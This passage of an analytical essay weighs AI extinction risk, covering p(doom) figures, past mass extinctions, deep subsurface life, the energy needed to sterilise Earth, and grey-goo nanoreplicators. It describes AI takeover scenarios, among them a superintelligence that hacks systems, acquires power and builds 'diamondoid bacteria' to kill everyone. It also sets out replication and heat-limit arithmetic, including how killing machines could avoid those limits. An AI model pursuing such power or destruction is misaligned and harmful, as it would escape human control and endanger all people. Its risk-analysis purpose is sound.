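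The September statements don't fill this gap. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which is the nearest Coxon came to describing a mechanism. Those abilities would help an AI gain control of physical systems, the second item on the RAND list, but they don't explain how it would reach isolated survivors or keep its own power stations running. Researchers who work with unreleased models may know better than anyone how capable AI will soon be, but that gives them no special knowledge of whether a fishing village could survive a pandemic. The RAND researchers, who began as sceptics, have come closer to describing how extinction could happen than the people who issued these warnings.

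Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, although he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate. He believes that working at the leading AI companies distorts employees' judgement, but admits that many of them have repeatedly been right about how fast AI would progress. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, went further on October 1, saying he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

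### What "doom" means

People in the field often give their estimates as "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several of these estimates and notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
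| Forecasters cited by Vermeer | Often 0 to 10% | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | All humans killed within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10 to 20% | "Doom" |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10 to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |

Two people with identical beliefs could have very different estimates in such a table. Suppose both think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, a 3% chance that it permanently ruins civilisation but leaves survivors, and a 12% chance that people live on under machines they can never again control. If one is asked about extinction and the other about doom, the first says 5%, while the second adds up all three and says 20%.

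Real forecasts show the same pattern. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12%. For forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, the figures were 0.38% and 2.13%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so even the extinction figures include futures in which the species might recover. The forecasts are also old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

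The period a forecast covers matters as much as the outcome. If a 10% risk of extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the remaining decades, the risk would be about 1.4% per decade. Hubinger's figure for the next decade is at least seven times that. The gap would be smaller for forecasters who expect most of the danger early.

The RAND list provides a check on the more extreme estimates of extinction risk. If extinction requires all four capabilities, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. Anyone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone must be at least that sure of each one, including that the AI will aim to cause extinction. Such confidence is easier to understand if "doom" includes a permanent loss of control, which requires much less.

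Hinton says that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts were of much use to governments. The forecasts do show that some well-informed people take the risk of extinction seriously, but they vary too widely, and cover too many different outcomes, for their average to be meaningful.

### Other species

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied human extinction and did not assess whether any of their routes to it would also kill all other life. The obstacles they describe mostly concern people, who can isolate themselves, move to cooler places and rebuild. Trees can do none of these things, though human diseases would not infect them.

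The disease route is a clear counterexample to Torres's inference from human extinction to the loss of the whole biosphere. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave nearly every other species alive, and many wild animals would benefit from the disappearance of farms, roads and hunters. Only something much less selective would threaten other species too, which is one reason some biologists worry about mirror bacteria. The nuclear route would do more damage to nature, but according to Vermeer it would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and many other animals and plants survived that impact.

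Extreme heating would do the most harm to life other than humans, because many animals and crops cannot survive much more heat than people can. But the RAND team asked only how hot the Earth would have to become to leave people nowhere to live. Some microbes grow in water hotter than 100°C, and a warmer atmosphere would take thousands of years to have much effect on microbes deep underground.

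## Mass extinctions: what survives, what recovers and what would be lost for good

To kill every organism on Earth, an AI would have to reach microbes that live kilometres down in solid rock and need little or nothing from the surface. Most life, by mass, is easier to reach. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes of it, mostly in stems and tree trunks. Bacteria hold about 70 billion, fungi 12 billion and animals 2 billion, including 60 million in humans. The sea covers 71% of the planet but contains only about 1% of the living carbon.

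The total mass of living things is a poor guide to how close life is to ending. It has roughly halved since before civilisation began, according to research that Bar-On and colleagues cite, but life on Earth is in no danger of ending as a result. The death of every animal would remove less than half of one per cent of the mass that remains.

They estimate that about 15% of living carbon is in the deep subsurface, but warn that the true figure for bacteria could be ten times higher or lower. Later the same year, *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* (2018) put all bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled microbes) at 23 to 31 billion tonnes of carbon, less than half the earlier figure of 77 billion. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Team Totals Immense Amount of Carbon in "Zombie" Bacteria*, deep life contains 245 to 385 times as much carbon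 as all humans. That is roughly 15 to 23 billion tonnes, or 3 to 5% of all living carbon. Even this lower estimate is about ten times the carbon in all animals.

Some deep microbes feed on organic matter that was made using sunlight and sank or was buried long ago, but others don't depend on sunlight at all. Beaver and Neufeld (2024), in *Microbial ecology of the deep terrestrial subsurface*, explain that radioactive elements in rock split water and release hydrogen, which microbes use for energy. In water from rock 2.8 kilometres down a South African gold mine, more than 99% of the DNA that researchers sequenced came from one species, *Desulforudis audaxviator*. Its genes suggest that it can live there alone, taking carbon and nitrogen from simple inorganic compounds and making all its own amino acids.

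An average cell at these depths may take centuries to divide, and some of the water in South African rock has had no contact with the surface for more than a billion years, according to Vidal, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *Subsurface Life on Earth as a Key to Unlock Extraterrestrial Mysteries*. Heat sets the lower limit for life. Rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, and the most heat-tolerant known microbes stop growing at about 122°C, so no known organism could live much below five kilometres. Anyone who claims that AI could end all life has to explain what would kill everything above that depth, on every continent and under every sea.

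### The worst extinctions on record

No mass extinction in the fossil record came close to ending all life. The worst was at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, when huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia released enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. Tropical seas warmed by around 10°C and much of the ocean lost its oxygen. Estimates of the share of marine species that died out range from about 80% to 96%, and most land vertebrates disappeared too. Even a loss of 96% would have left thousands of species from which life could recover. On land, a stout plant-eater called *Lystrosaurus* became the most common large animal in many places.

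The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, followed the impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres wide. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, report that about 75% of species died. Among land animals heavier than 25 kilograms, only a few cold-blooded species survived. Yet about 90% of bony fish species survived, and the deep sea was hardly affected. Dust and soot blocked the sunlight, which was fatal for large animals that needed fresh plants every day and for the large predators that ate them. Creatures that could live on debris, lie dormant or go without food for months were much less affected.

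How long recovery took depends on what one counts. Plankton were living in the asteroid's crater within a few years, but the number of plankton species took about ten million years to return to roughly its earlier level. After the Permian extinction, coal disappears from the geological record for about ten million years, apparently because there were no swamp forests to form it. Coral reefs took about as long to return, and a different group of corals built them. The trilobites never came back, and neither did the large dinosaurs. An ecosystem such as a reef can therefore recover even though the species that died out are lost for good.

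Ten million years is about 30 times as long as our species has existed, so even a loss from which the biosphere fully recovers in that time is irreversible for any human purpose.

Only a planet where life survived can have geologists, so the fossil record has the same bias that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the safety argument for particle colliders. The record shows how disasters of a known size affected life, but it is much weaker evidence of how often worse disasters happen.

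Around 2.4 billion years ago, living things changed the planet more thoroughly than any asteroid has since. Microbes called cyanobacteria had evolved a way to use sunlight to split water, releasing oxygen as waste, and the oxygen began to build up in the air. Geologists call this the Great Oxidation. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It may also have destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm, which would help to explain the severe ice ages of the time. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, because they left so few fossils.

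The rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, caused by cyanobacteria, is the best precedent for the fear that something able to copy itself could remake the whole Earth. The cyanobacteria did this without intent, and nothing stopped them. But the change took many millions of years and did not sterilise the planet. Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, in animals' guts and deep underground. The change was also irreversible, though few people would want to undo it, since all large animals depend on oxygen.

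### Boiling the oceans

Sloan and colleagues asked what it would take for an event in space to kill everything on a planet like Earth. Their test was whether tardigrades would survive. These eight-legged animals are about half a millimetre long and can survive 150°C for a few minutes and hundreds of times the radiation dose that would kill a human. Sloan and colleagues assumed that an event that killed every tardigrade would also kill everything else.

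Most disasters fail this test because of the sea. An asteroid that blotted out the Sun would not harm animals around volcanic vents on the ocean floor. Radiation from an exploding star would have to pass through kilometres of water, and any burst strong enough to kill a tardigrade at the bottom would boil the water above it first. Stripping away the atmosphere would take more energy than boiling the oceans. That left heat, and the energy required to heat the oceans is

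E = M × C × T

where M is the mass of the oceans, C is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C, and T is the rise in temperature. For a rise of 100°C,

E = 1.35 × 10²¹ kg × 4,184 J/kg°C × 100°C ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules

The asteroid that ended the Cretaceous released about a thousandth of that energy. Exploding all the world's nuclear weapons would release less than a ten-millionth of it. At its present rate, humanity would take about a million years to use that much energy, and nearly all of the heat would escape into space during that time. This would not necessarily hold for machines that used far more energy.

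An asteroid would need a mass of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms to carry enough energy. Sloan and colleagues count only 19 known asteroids that large, along with a few dwarf planets, and put the chance of such an impact at no more than about one in 100,000 per billion years. An exploding star would have to be within about 0.13 light years, but the nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light years away.

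They call their figure a lower bound, because an impact would not spread its heat evenly through the water. The figure also covers only heating the oceans, and turning them to steam would take about six times as much energy. But it is too high in another respect, because the tardigrades that survive extreme heat are dried out and dormant. Active ones, in water, can die within a day at about 40°C. Most of the ocean is only a few degrees above freezing, so warming it by 40°C, which would take two-fifths of the energy in their figure, might kill nearly every animal in the sea.

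Microbes are a different matter, because some of them grow at temperatures that would kill any active animal. If the sea reached 100°C and stayed there, microbes that can live at 122°C could survive in it, and in the top several hundred metres of rock. Those further down would be protected for a while by the slowness with which heat travels through rock. As a rough rule, the time it takes is

t ≈ d² / κ

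where d is the depth and κ, a measure of how fast heat spreads, is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second for rock. At a depth of one kilometre, t is about 30,000 years. At three kilometres it is nearly 300,000. If the surface cooled before then, the microbes in the gold mine might hardly be affected.

Research on the young Earth supports this. *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (2022) points out that life underground could survive an impact that vaporised the whole ocean. Only an impact that melted the surface and upper crust everywhere would be certain to kill everything, and that would take an object 1,300 to 2,000 kilometres across. At 20 kilometres per second, even the smaller of these would carry more than a thousand times the energy that Sloan and colleagues calculated. *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World* models about 40 impacts between 4.5 and 4.29 billion years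 ago that could have vaporised the oceans, nearly all of them early in that period. After about 4.43 billion years ago, some part of the crust may always have been cool enough for life. Stephen Mojzsis, who modelled a later bombardment, said it "pruned" the tree of life (University of Colorado Boulder (2009)).

Less energy than the threshold might be enough if it set off a runaway greenhouse, in which seawater evaporates, the vapour traps heat, and more seawater evaporates. The Sun would supply the rest of the heat. Sloan and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the energy needed by a factor of about 100, although they say that the details are not known. The threshold also applies only to killing with heat. A poison or predator that spread by itself could kill with very little energy, though it would still have to get into the rock.

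### Would intelligence evolve again?

If humans died out and other life survived, another species might one day build a civilisation. How likely that is depends heavily on what survives. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. The table compares this with how long evolution took to produce humans from each starting point.

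| Most complex life left | Time evolution took from there to humans | Would it fit in the time left? |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | About 7 million years | Easily |
| Small mammals | About 66 million years | Easily |
| Simple animals | About 600 million years | Probably |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 1.6 to 1.9 billion years | No |
| Bacteria and archaea | 3.5 to 4.1 billion years | No |
| Nothing | 4.2 to 4.4 billion years | No |

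The collapse of complex life would be much harder to reverse than human extinction, even if every kind of microbe survived. The loss of all life would be harder still to reverse. Every living cell carries genes copied from earlier cells in a chain that goes back about four billion years, and if the last copies were destroyed, life would have to begin again.

But the table shows only how long evolution took once. It might be faster a second time, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that it could easily be much slower. They start from a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed. Intelligence took about four billion years to appear, and the Earth will be fit for complex life for only about five or six billion in total. These times are oddly similar, since the speed of evolution has nothing to do with the lifetime of a star. Carter suggested that intelligence usually takes far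 longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so it never appears on most planets, and on the few where it does, it is likely to appear late.

To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the path to humans as a series of up to four unlikely steps: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. Each step has some average waiting time, β. The dates of the steps are evidence about β, but a biased kind, because nobody would be here to look at them if any step had failed. For a single step, the chance density of its happening at time t, given that it happened before the planet's time L ran out, is

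p(t) = (1/β) e^(−t/β) / (1 − e^(−L/β))

As β gets very large, this approaches 1/L, which doesn't depend on β. Suppose L is 5 billion years. A step with an average wait of 50 billion years would happen within that time on about one planet in ten, and a step with an average wait of 5,000 billion years on about one in a thousand. But on the planets where it did happen, it would be about equally likely to come early or late in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell from the date alone which kind of step it was.

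The analysis began by assuming almost nothing about the waiting times, which could be anything from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. With three steps, this starting assumption put 27% weight on a planet like Earth having more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Taking the dates into account reduced that weight to below 1%.

This result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the analysis ruled out average waits of more than about 40 billion years for any of the three steps, it would give a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than one-in-ten chance of arising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think so low a limit is unreasonable because biologists know so little about how these steps happened. They also consider the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's own existence as evidence for theories with many observers. It would reverse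 their result, but they point out that it also has strange consequences, such as nearly guaranteeing that the universe is enormous or infinite.

Even if they are right, intelligence might well return after human extinction. Their result concerns the whole path from lifeless chemistry, while most of that path would still be in place if only humans died. Life, complex cells and sex would all be there, as would apes, crows and elephants. Only the last step would have to happen again, and its chance of doing so within a billion years is

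1 − e^(−1/β)

with β now in billions of years. If the average wait is one billion years, the chance is 63%. If it is ten billion, the chance is about 10%, and if it is 1,000 billion, about one in a thousand. Nobody knows which of these is closest. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued for long odds because, of about 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one became intelligent in the human way. Carl Sagan replied that there might be a great many routes to intelligence, so that one of them could be likely to succeed even if each was very unlikely.

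*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that intelligent life may have evolved without any improbable steps. Complex life may instead have had to wait for the planet to become suitable, an explanation that *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* lists among the alternatives. Earth has had enough oxygen for humans for only about 800 million years. If the wait was mainly for oxygen, another intelligent species could appear fairly soon, because the oxygen is already there.

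Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which intelligence and land vertebrates could not evolve until there was enough oxygen. Faster rates became more likely, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

The oxygen explanation is another reason to distinguish human extinction from larger losses. If everything that photosynthesises died, the oxygen in the air would react with rocks and volcanic gases, and most of it would be gone within several million years. Any microbes left underground would then have to repeat the long process of filling the air with oxygen, as well as the evolution of complex bodies. If cyanobacteria survived, much of that delay might be avoided.

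### How much would be lost

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) thought most people underestimate how bad human extinction would be. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years, so the second war might prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

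Today, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and leave 80 million. If the survivors' descendants returned to present numbers and lasted a million years, with 100 million births a year, 100 trillion people would be born. The second war would prevent all of those births. The difference between the wars depends on whether the survivors could recover. If they were certain to die out within a century, the two wars would be almost equally bad by this measure.

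Parfit says that people with very different values could agree with him. Utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, while those who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would mourn the science, art and moral progress that might have come later. But he predicted that most people would not share his judgement, and a study described in The Psychologist found that they do not.

Some philosophers do not share it either. Roberts (2025) holds in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that a world where someone chooses not to have a third child is, other things being equal, exactly as good as a world where the child exists. If the same is true of all future people, the absence of the 100 trillion does not make the outcome worse. The second war would then be worse than the first mainly because of 80 million more deaths, and most people would be right about which difference is greater.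 Extinction would still be terrible on this view because of what it does to the people it kills.

Parfit's argument extends to other life. Suppose the future of intelligent life on Earth is worth 100, and if humans die out there is a 10% chance that another species would replace them and create an equally valuable future. Human extinction then destroys an expected 90, and the loss of all life destroys 100. If the chance of a replacement is only one in a thousand, the losses are 99.9 and 100, so by this measure it would hardly matter whether forests and whales survived. Most people would find this hard to accept, presumably because they value forests and whales for more than what might evolve from them.

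The philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) tried to draw out this belief in 1973 with a story about the last man on Earth. In the version in The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment*, the last man knows that humanity will end with him, and he spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. No human will be worse off, yet he seems to be doing something wrong. According to the philosopher Freya Mathews, Routley concluded that natural things would have value even if nobody existed to value them.

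The story more easily supports a weaker conclusion. Many of the man's victims are animals that would otherwise have gone on living, so anyone who cares about animals can condemn him without believing that a moss or a microbe matters in itself. A better test would leave him only plants and microbes to kill. Some people would still object, but perhaps more to the kind of person who would do this than to the result. They could check by asking whether it would be as bad if an asteroid did the same thing after he died. Lamb's *The Last Man* examines what the example does and does not show.

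Other philosophers, such as Oscar Horta, doubt that the lives of most wild animals are good for the animals themselves. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a year. In a stable population, on average two of a female's offspring survive to replace her and her mate, and nearly all the others starve or are eaten, most of them very young. If those young animals can suffer, and their short lives contain more pain than pleasure, then wild nature may contain more suffering than happiness. The collapse of complex life would end that suffering, and some people would say it made the world better.

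Each step in that argument is uncertain. Nobody knows whether a newly hatched fish feels anything, or how to weigh a few minutes of its pain against years of an elephant's life. The argument also gives no reason to want microbes gone, since they almost certainly do not suffer, unless one fears that they would evolve into animals again. As with the dam in the invented valley, people who are unsure whether wild lives are worth living have reason to wait, and they might meanwhile find ways to reduce the animals' suffering.

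## Self-replicating machines that consume living matter

A machine that built copies of itself from living things could do great damage with little energy of its own, because whatever it ate would supply both its materials and its fuel. The engineer K. Eric Drexler warned of such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things molecule by molecule. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his warning that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the land with foliage no animal could eat. Drexler also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

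People who followed the subject called the danger from such machines the grey goo problem, though the name is not a literal description of them. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), fears of this kind led to guidelines for developing nanotechnology safely.

Drexler worried about a laboratory accident, but Freitas thinks one is very unlikely, because the machines would be so hard to design that somebody would have to work towards them deliberately for a long time. AI therefore came into the argument as a designer that might be clever enough to do this work and have a reason to. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence using human laboratories to make "diamondoid bacteria", which would multiply on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist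 who writes as titotal, traces the phrase to a 2021 post by Yudkowsky. It also reports that Torres, who had argued that a superintelligence could obliterate the biosphere, called this method "patently ridiculous".

The machines Yudkowsky describes would get their materials from the air and attack people, so they could cause human extinction without harming other life. The machines Drexler describes would threaten nearly everything on Earth's surface.

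*Grey goo requires AI* argues that self-replicating machines would be dangerous only with a powerful AI inside them, because they would have to find energy and materials in many different places and overcome human resistance. The point about resistance is plausible, but bacteria live almost everywhere on Earth without intelligence, so a replicator might also spread widely without it.

### Two hours on paper

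Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how fast grey goo could spread. He assumed that the machines would be made largely of diamond-like carbon. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, while the rocks of the Earth's crust contain about 0.03%, so a forest would provide such machines with far more carbon than the same weight of rock, as well as fuel.

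Freitas put the total mass of living matter at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, with enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. He estimated that the smallest machine able to do the job would contain at least 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, about as much as the smallest living cells. It might copy itself in 100 seconds. If the machines never ran short of anything, their total mass M after a time t would be

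M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. The time needed to convert everything is then

t = τ × ln(M/M₀) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. For the first hour nobody would notice much, because all the machines together would weigh about seven grams. Half of the conversion would take place in the last 69 seconds.

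The amount of living matter barely affects how long conversion would take. Bar-On and colleagues' estimate of living carbon is about half of Freitas's, and using it would shorten the process by only 69 seconds. The time depends almost entirely on how fast the machines copy themselves, which Freitas derived from the speed of a mechanical arm that existed only as a design. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, conversion would take 21 hours.

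The same arithmetic gives an absurd answer for real organisms. The descendants of one bacterium that weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and divides every 20 minutes would reach the mass of Freitas's machines after about 100 doublings, or 33 hours. This has not happened in the more than three billion years that bacteria have existed, because they run out of food, poison their surroundings and get eaten. The 7,600-second figure is a mathematical limit on how fast perfect machines with unlimited food could multiply. It does not show whether anyone could make such a machine or how well one would work outdoors.

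Freitas also considered what would slow the machines down, such as the time they need to travel. If they drifted on the wind at ten metres per second, they would spread only 76 kilometres in 7,600 seconds and take about a month to reach the whole planet. But someone could largely remove this limit by releasing them in a great many places at once.

Scarce elements would also slow the machines. The designs Freitas examined contained up to 8% sulphur, while living matter contains about 0.2%, so a machine might have to process 41 times as much living matter as it would otherwise need. Getting enough sulphur would lengthen the process from two hours to three and a half days, though other designs might need less of it. Very slow machines would also have to consume living matter faster than it regrows. Freitas thought this would require removing somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter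 each year.

### The heat limit

Waste heat turned out to be the tightest limit. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules, unless the designers made a special effort to save energy. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore

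t = E / (A × ε × σ × T⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat released by the last doubling, A is the Earth's surface area, S is the power arriving from the Sun, T is the average surface temperature, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates heat. The denominator is the rate at which the planet can lose extra heat at temperature T. If the machines worked faster than this limit allows, they would raise the temperature above T, and above the boiling point of water the heat would cook the living matter they consume.

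Freitas's results for the last doubling include these:

| Rise in average temperature | At 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 10 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days |
| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 1 day |

The top left figure is Freitas's main result, which he rounded to 20 months. He chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice a rise that large at once. Faster machines would run hotter, so people would find them sooner. Slower ones would take years, and people could find them by sampling soil, seawater and air. Freitas concluded that in every case he examined, defenders who kept watch would have time to act. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological artificial organisms that feed themselves.

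The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, found Freitas's numbers useful but his conclusion misleading. The 20-month estimate applies only if the machines work slowly enough to avoid notice, and Finney argued that people would notice New York disappearing even without a detectable rise in temperature. He also doubted the figure of 100 megajoules, because Freitas himself gave a figure of 38 for green plants. At 10 megajoules, a process that Freitas expected to take seven months with 19°C of warming would take about three weeks.

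Freitas's figure of 20 months looks too long even at 100 megajoules. His times imply that the machines would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, but he estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³. Machines with no other fuel could not release more than that, and any sunlight they collected would have warmed the Earth anyway. With 4°C of warming, the planet could radiate away the extra 10²³ joules in about four months.

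The machines are also easier to detect than to stop. In another of Freitas's scenarios, machines that live on air and sunlight multiply until they block out the Sun. Instruments could detect a 1% dimming, but complete darkness would follow only about three and a half hours later. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but defenders would still need a fleet of cleaning machines ready to launch. Freitas proposed guarding plants, animals and fungi against a deliberate attack with about 10²¹ microscopic robots, which would inspect each of their cells about once a year. Finney observed that the attackers in the heat calculation were less efficient than grass, while this defense would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable.

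### Killing takes less energy than converting

Peter McCluskey (2000) made a more basic objection in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a mailing-list reply to Finney. The heat limit applies to machines that turn living matter into more machines, but an organism dies long before machines have converted all of it. McCluskey imagined machines that used 10% of what they consumed for copying and stored the rest. They would release about a tenth of the heat, so they could spread about ten times as fast, cutting Freitas's 20 months to two. McCluskey saw no reason to think this was the most dangerous strategy, and argued that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to kill.

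According to Freitas's figures, if the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and the Earth warms by no more than 19°C, heat starts to slow them only when they weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms in total, or one part in 100,000 of all living matter. If a smaller mass of machines could kill everything on the surface, heat would not slow them before they did so. This is a real possibility, because some poisons kill an animal at a much smaller fraction of its weight.

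Freitas considered machines built to destroy living matter without converting it, but he calculated no heat limit for them. He relied on defenders finding them while they were still multiplying, and admitted that the defenders would lose most of their advantages once the destruction began. McCluskey doubted that early detection would be enough, since people have often spotted epidemics, wildfires and invasions early and still failed to contain them.

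Machines that killed organisms without converting them into more machines would avoid the heat limit. The limit from scarce elements would also be weaker, because fewer machines need less sulphur. The other limits would change much less. The machines would still have to reach every organism, and they would need a way of killing that worked on oak trees, krill and mushrooms alike. They would also have to multiply outdoors, and it is still an open question whether anyone could build machines that do.

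### Could anyone build one?

Living cells are self-replicating molecular machines, and they cover the planet, so such machines are physically possible. Grey goo would have to outdo cells, and the blogger bhauth argues in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023) that a machine with a fundamentally different design could not. At ordinary temperatures, molecules shake so violently that a tiny rigid arm could not reliably put an atom in the right place. Cells solve this problem with enzymes, flexible molecules that grip other molecules and change shape as they drive a reaction. Enzymes generally need water. A machine that contained enzymes, water and everything needed to make more enzymes would be a cell with mechanical arms added, and the arms would be a burden. Building with diamond would be harder still, because it requires very reactive chemicals and a high vacuum, which a microscopic machine could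 hardly maintain in wet soil.

Several readers objected that bhauth had considered the problems one at a time, although a designer could change several things at once. One pointed to computer simulations of tools that place carbon atoms and are unlike enzymes. Another suggested using biology for eating and multiplying, and rigid machinery only for the tasks that biology does badly. Such a device would be much closer to existing life than Drexler's, and the doubts about diamond would hardly apply to it.

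When people argue that a superintelligence might find a way to build a better replicator, bhauth answers that it might also find a way to travel faster than light. The comparison goes too far, because faster-than-light travel would break a known law of physics and a better replicator might not. But the burden of proof is on those who predict such a machine. Accurate simulations of even small structures can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, as titotal points out. An AI that was much better at science would shorten the search, but it would probably still have to test its designs in a laboratory, where people might notice.

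GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* considers it highly uncertain whether anyone could make grey goo, and adds that doing so would take deliberate design. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* guesses that advanced nanotechnology has a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, probably after a long period of clear warning signs. That guess is of limited use here because it excludes transformative AI, and a superintelligence would be transformative.

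Drexler came to think that industry had no need for free-living replicators. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that machines which do not replicate themselves could make molecular products more simply and efficiently. A lathe can make parts for another lathe, but it relies on people for steel and electricity and does not have to gather them from its surroundings. A molecular factory could likewise rely on people for its materials and power. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to an "overactive fear".

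Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted from more serious problems, such as competition between countries. He and Phoenix still thought runaway replicators were possible in principle. If their argument is right, manufacturers lack the main commercial reason to build anything close to grey goo, which removes most of the risk of an accident. A person or machine that wanted to destroy life would still have a reason to build it.

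Laboratory work has progressed since then, though it started late. Freitas and Merkle had led a project to build a molecular factory. According to titotal, they planned to master atom-by-atom assembly by 2023 and be selling factories by 2030, but the papers on the project's list were all theory or simulation.

In May 2026 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies that included both men reported real assembly in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026). The team placed carbon atoms two at a time on a silicon surface by pressing molecules against it and pulling them away. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon on top of carbon to make chains of four atoms. The four kinds of step they counted succeeded 84% to 97% of the time.

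A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues from the same company reported removing silicon atoms as well as adding carbon (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). On bare silicon, their first tool gave the intended result only about half the time, which limited them to about five steps in a row. After they changed one atom in the tool's core and shortened its legs, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

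These results are impressive but very far from grey goo. Freitas's smallest replicator has 70 million atoms, about four million times as many as the X. A machine that placed atoms in pairs would need 35 million steps to build it, and would have an even chance of making no mistakes only if it failed about once in 50 million attempts. A run of 163 successes is consistent with a failure rate of almost 2%. A practical machine would correct its errors, as cells do, and Blue and colleagues did remove some stray atoms. But nothing they built can move, feed itself or copy anything.

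The experiments only partly answer bhauth's doubts. They show that people can place carbon atoms mechanically, without enzymes. But the researchers worked in an extreme vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where atoms hardly vibrate. bhauth had already accepted that such chemistry might work in a high vacuum. Nobody has done it in warm, wet soil, where grey goo would have to operate.

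### What would survive underground

Freitas's main concern was the "surface biosphere". He knew that bacteria live in rock down to about three kilometres, but he gave reasons to think the machines would do badly there. Sunlight does not reach the rock, and radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of it, while the machine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. Deep rock also has no oxygen for burning oil or other buried carbon. The machines would have trouble moving around, too. When engineers injected bacteria into the ground to clean up pollution, the cells tended to stick to minerals and did not travel far.

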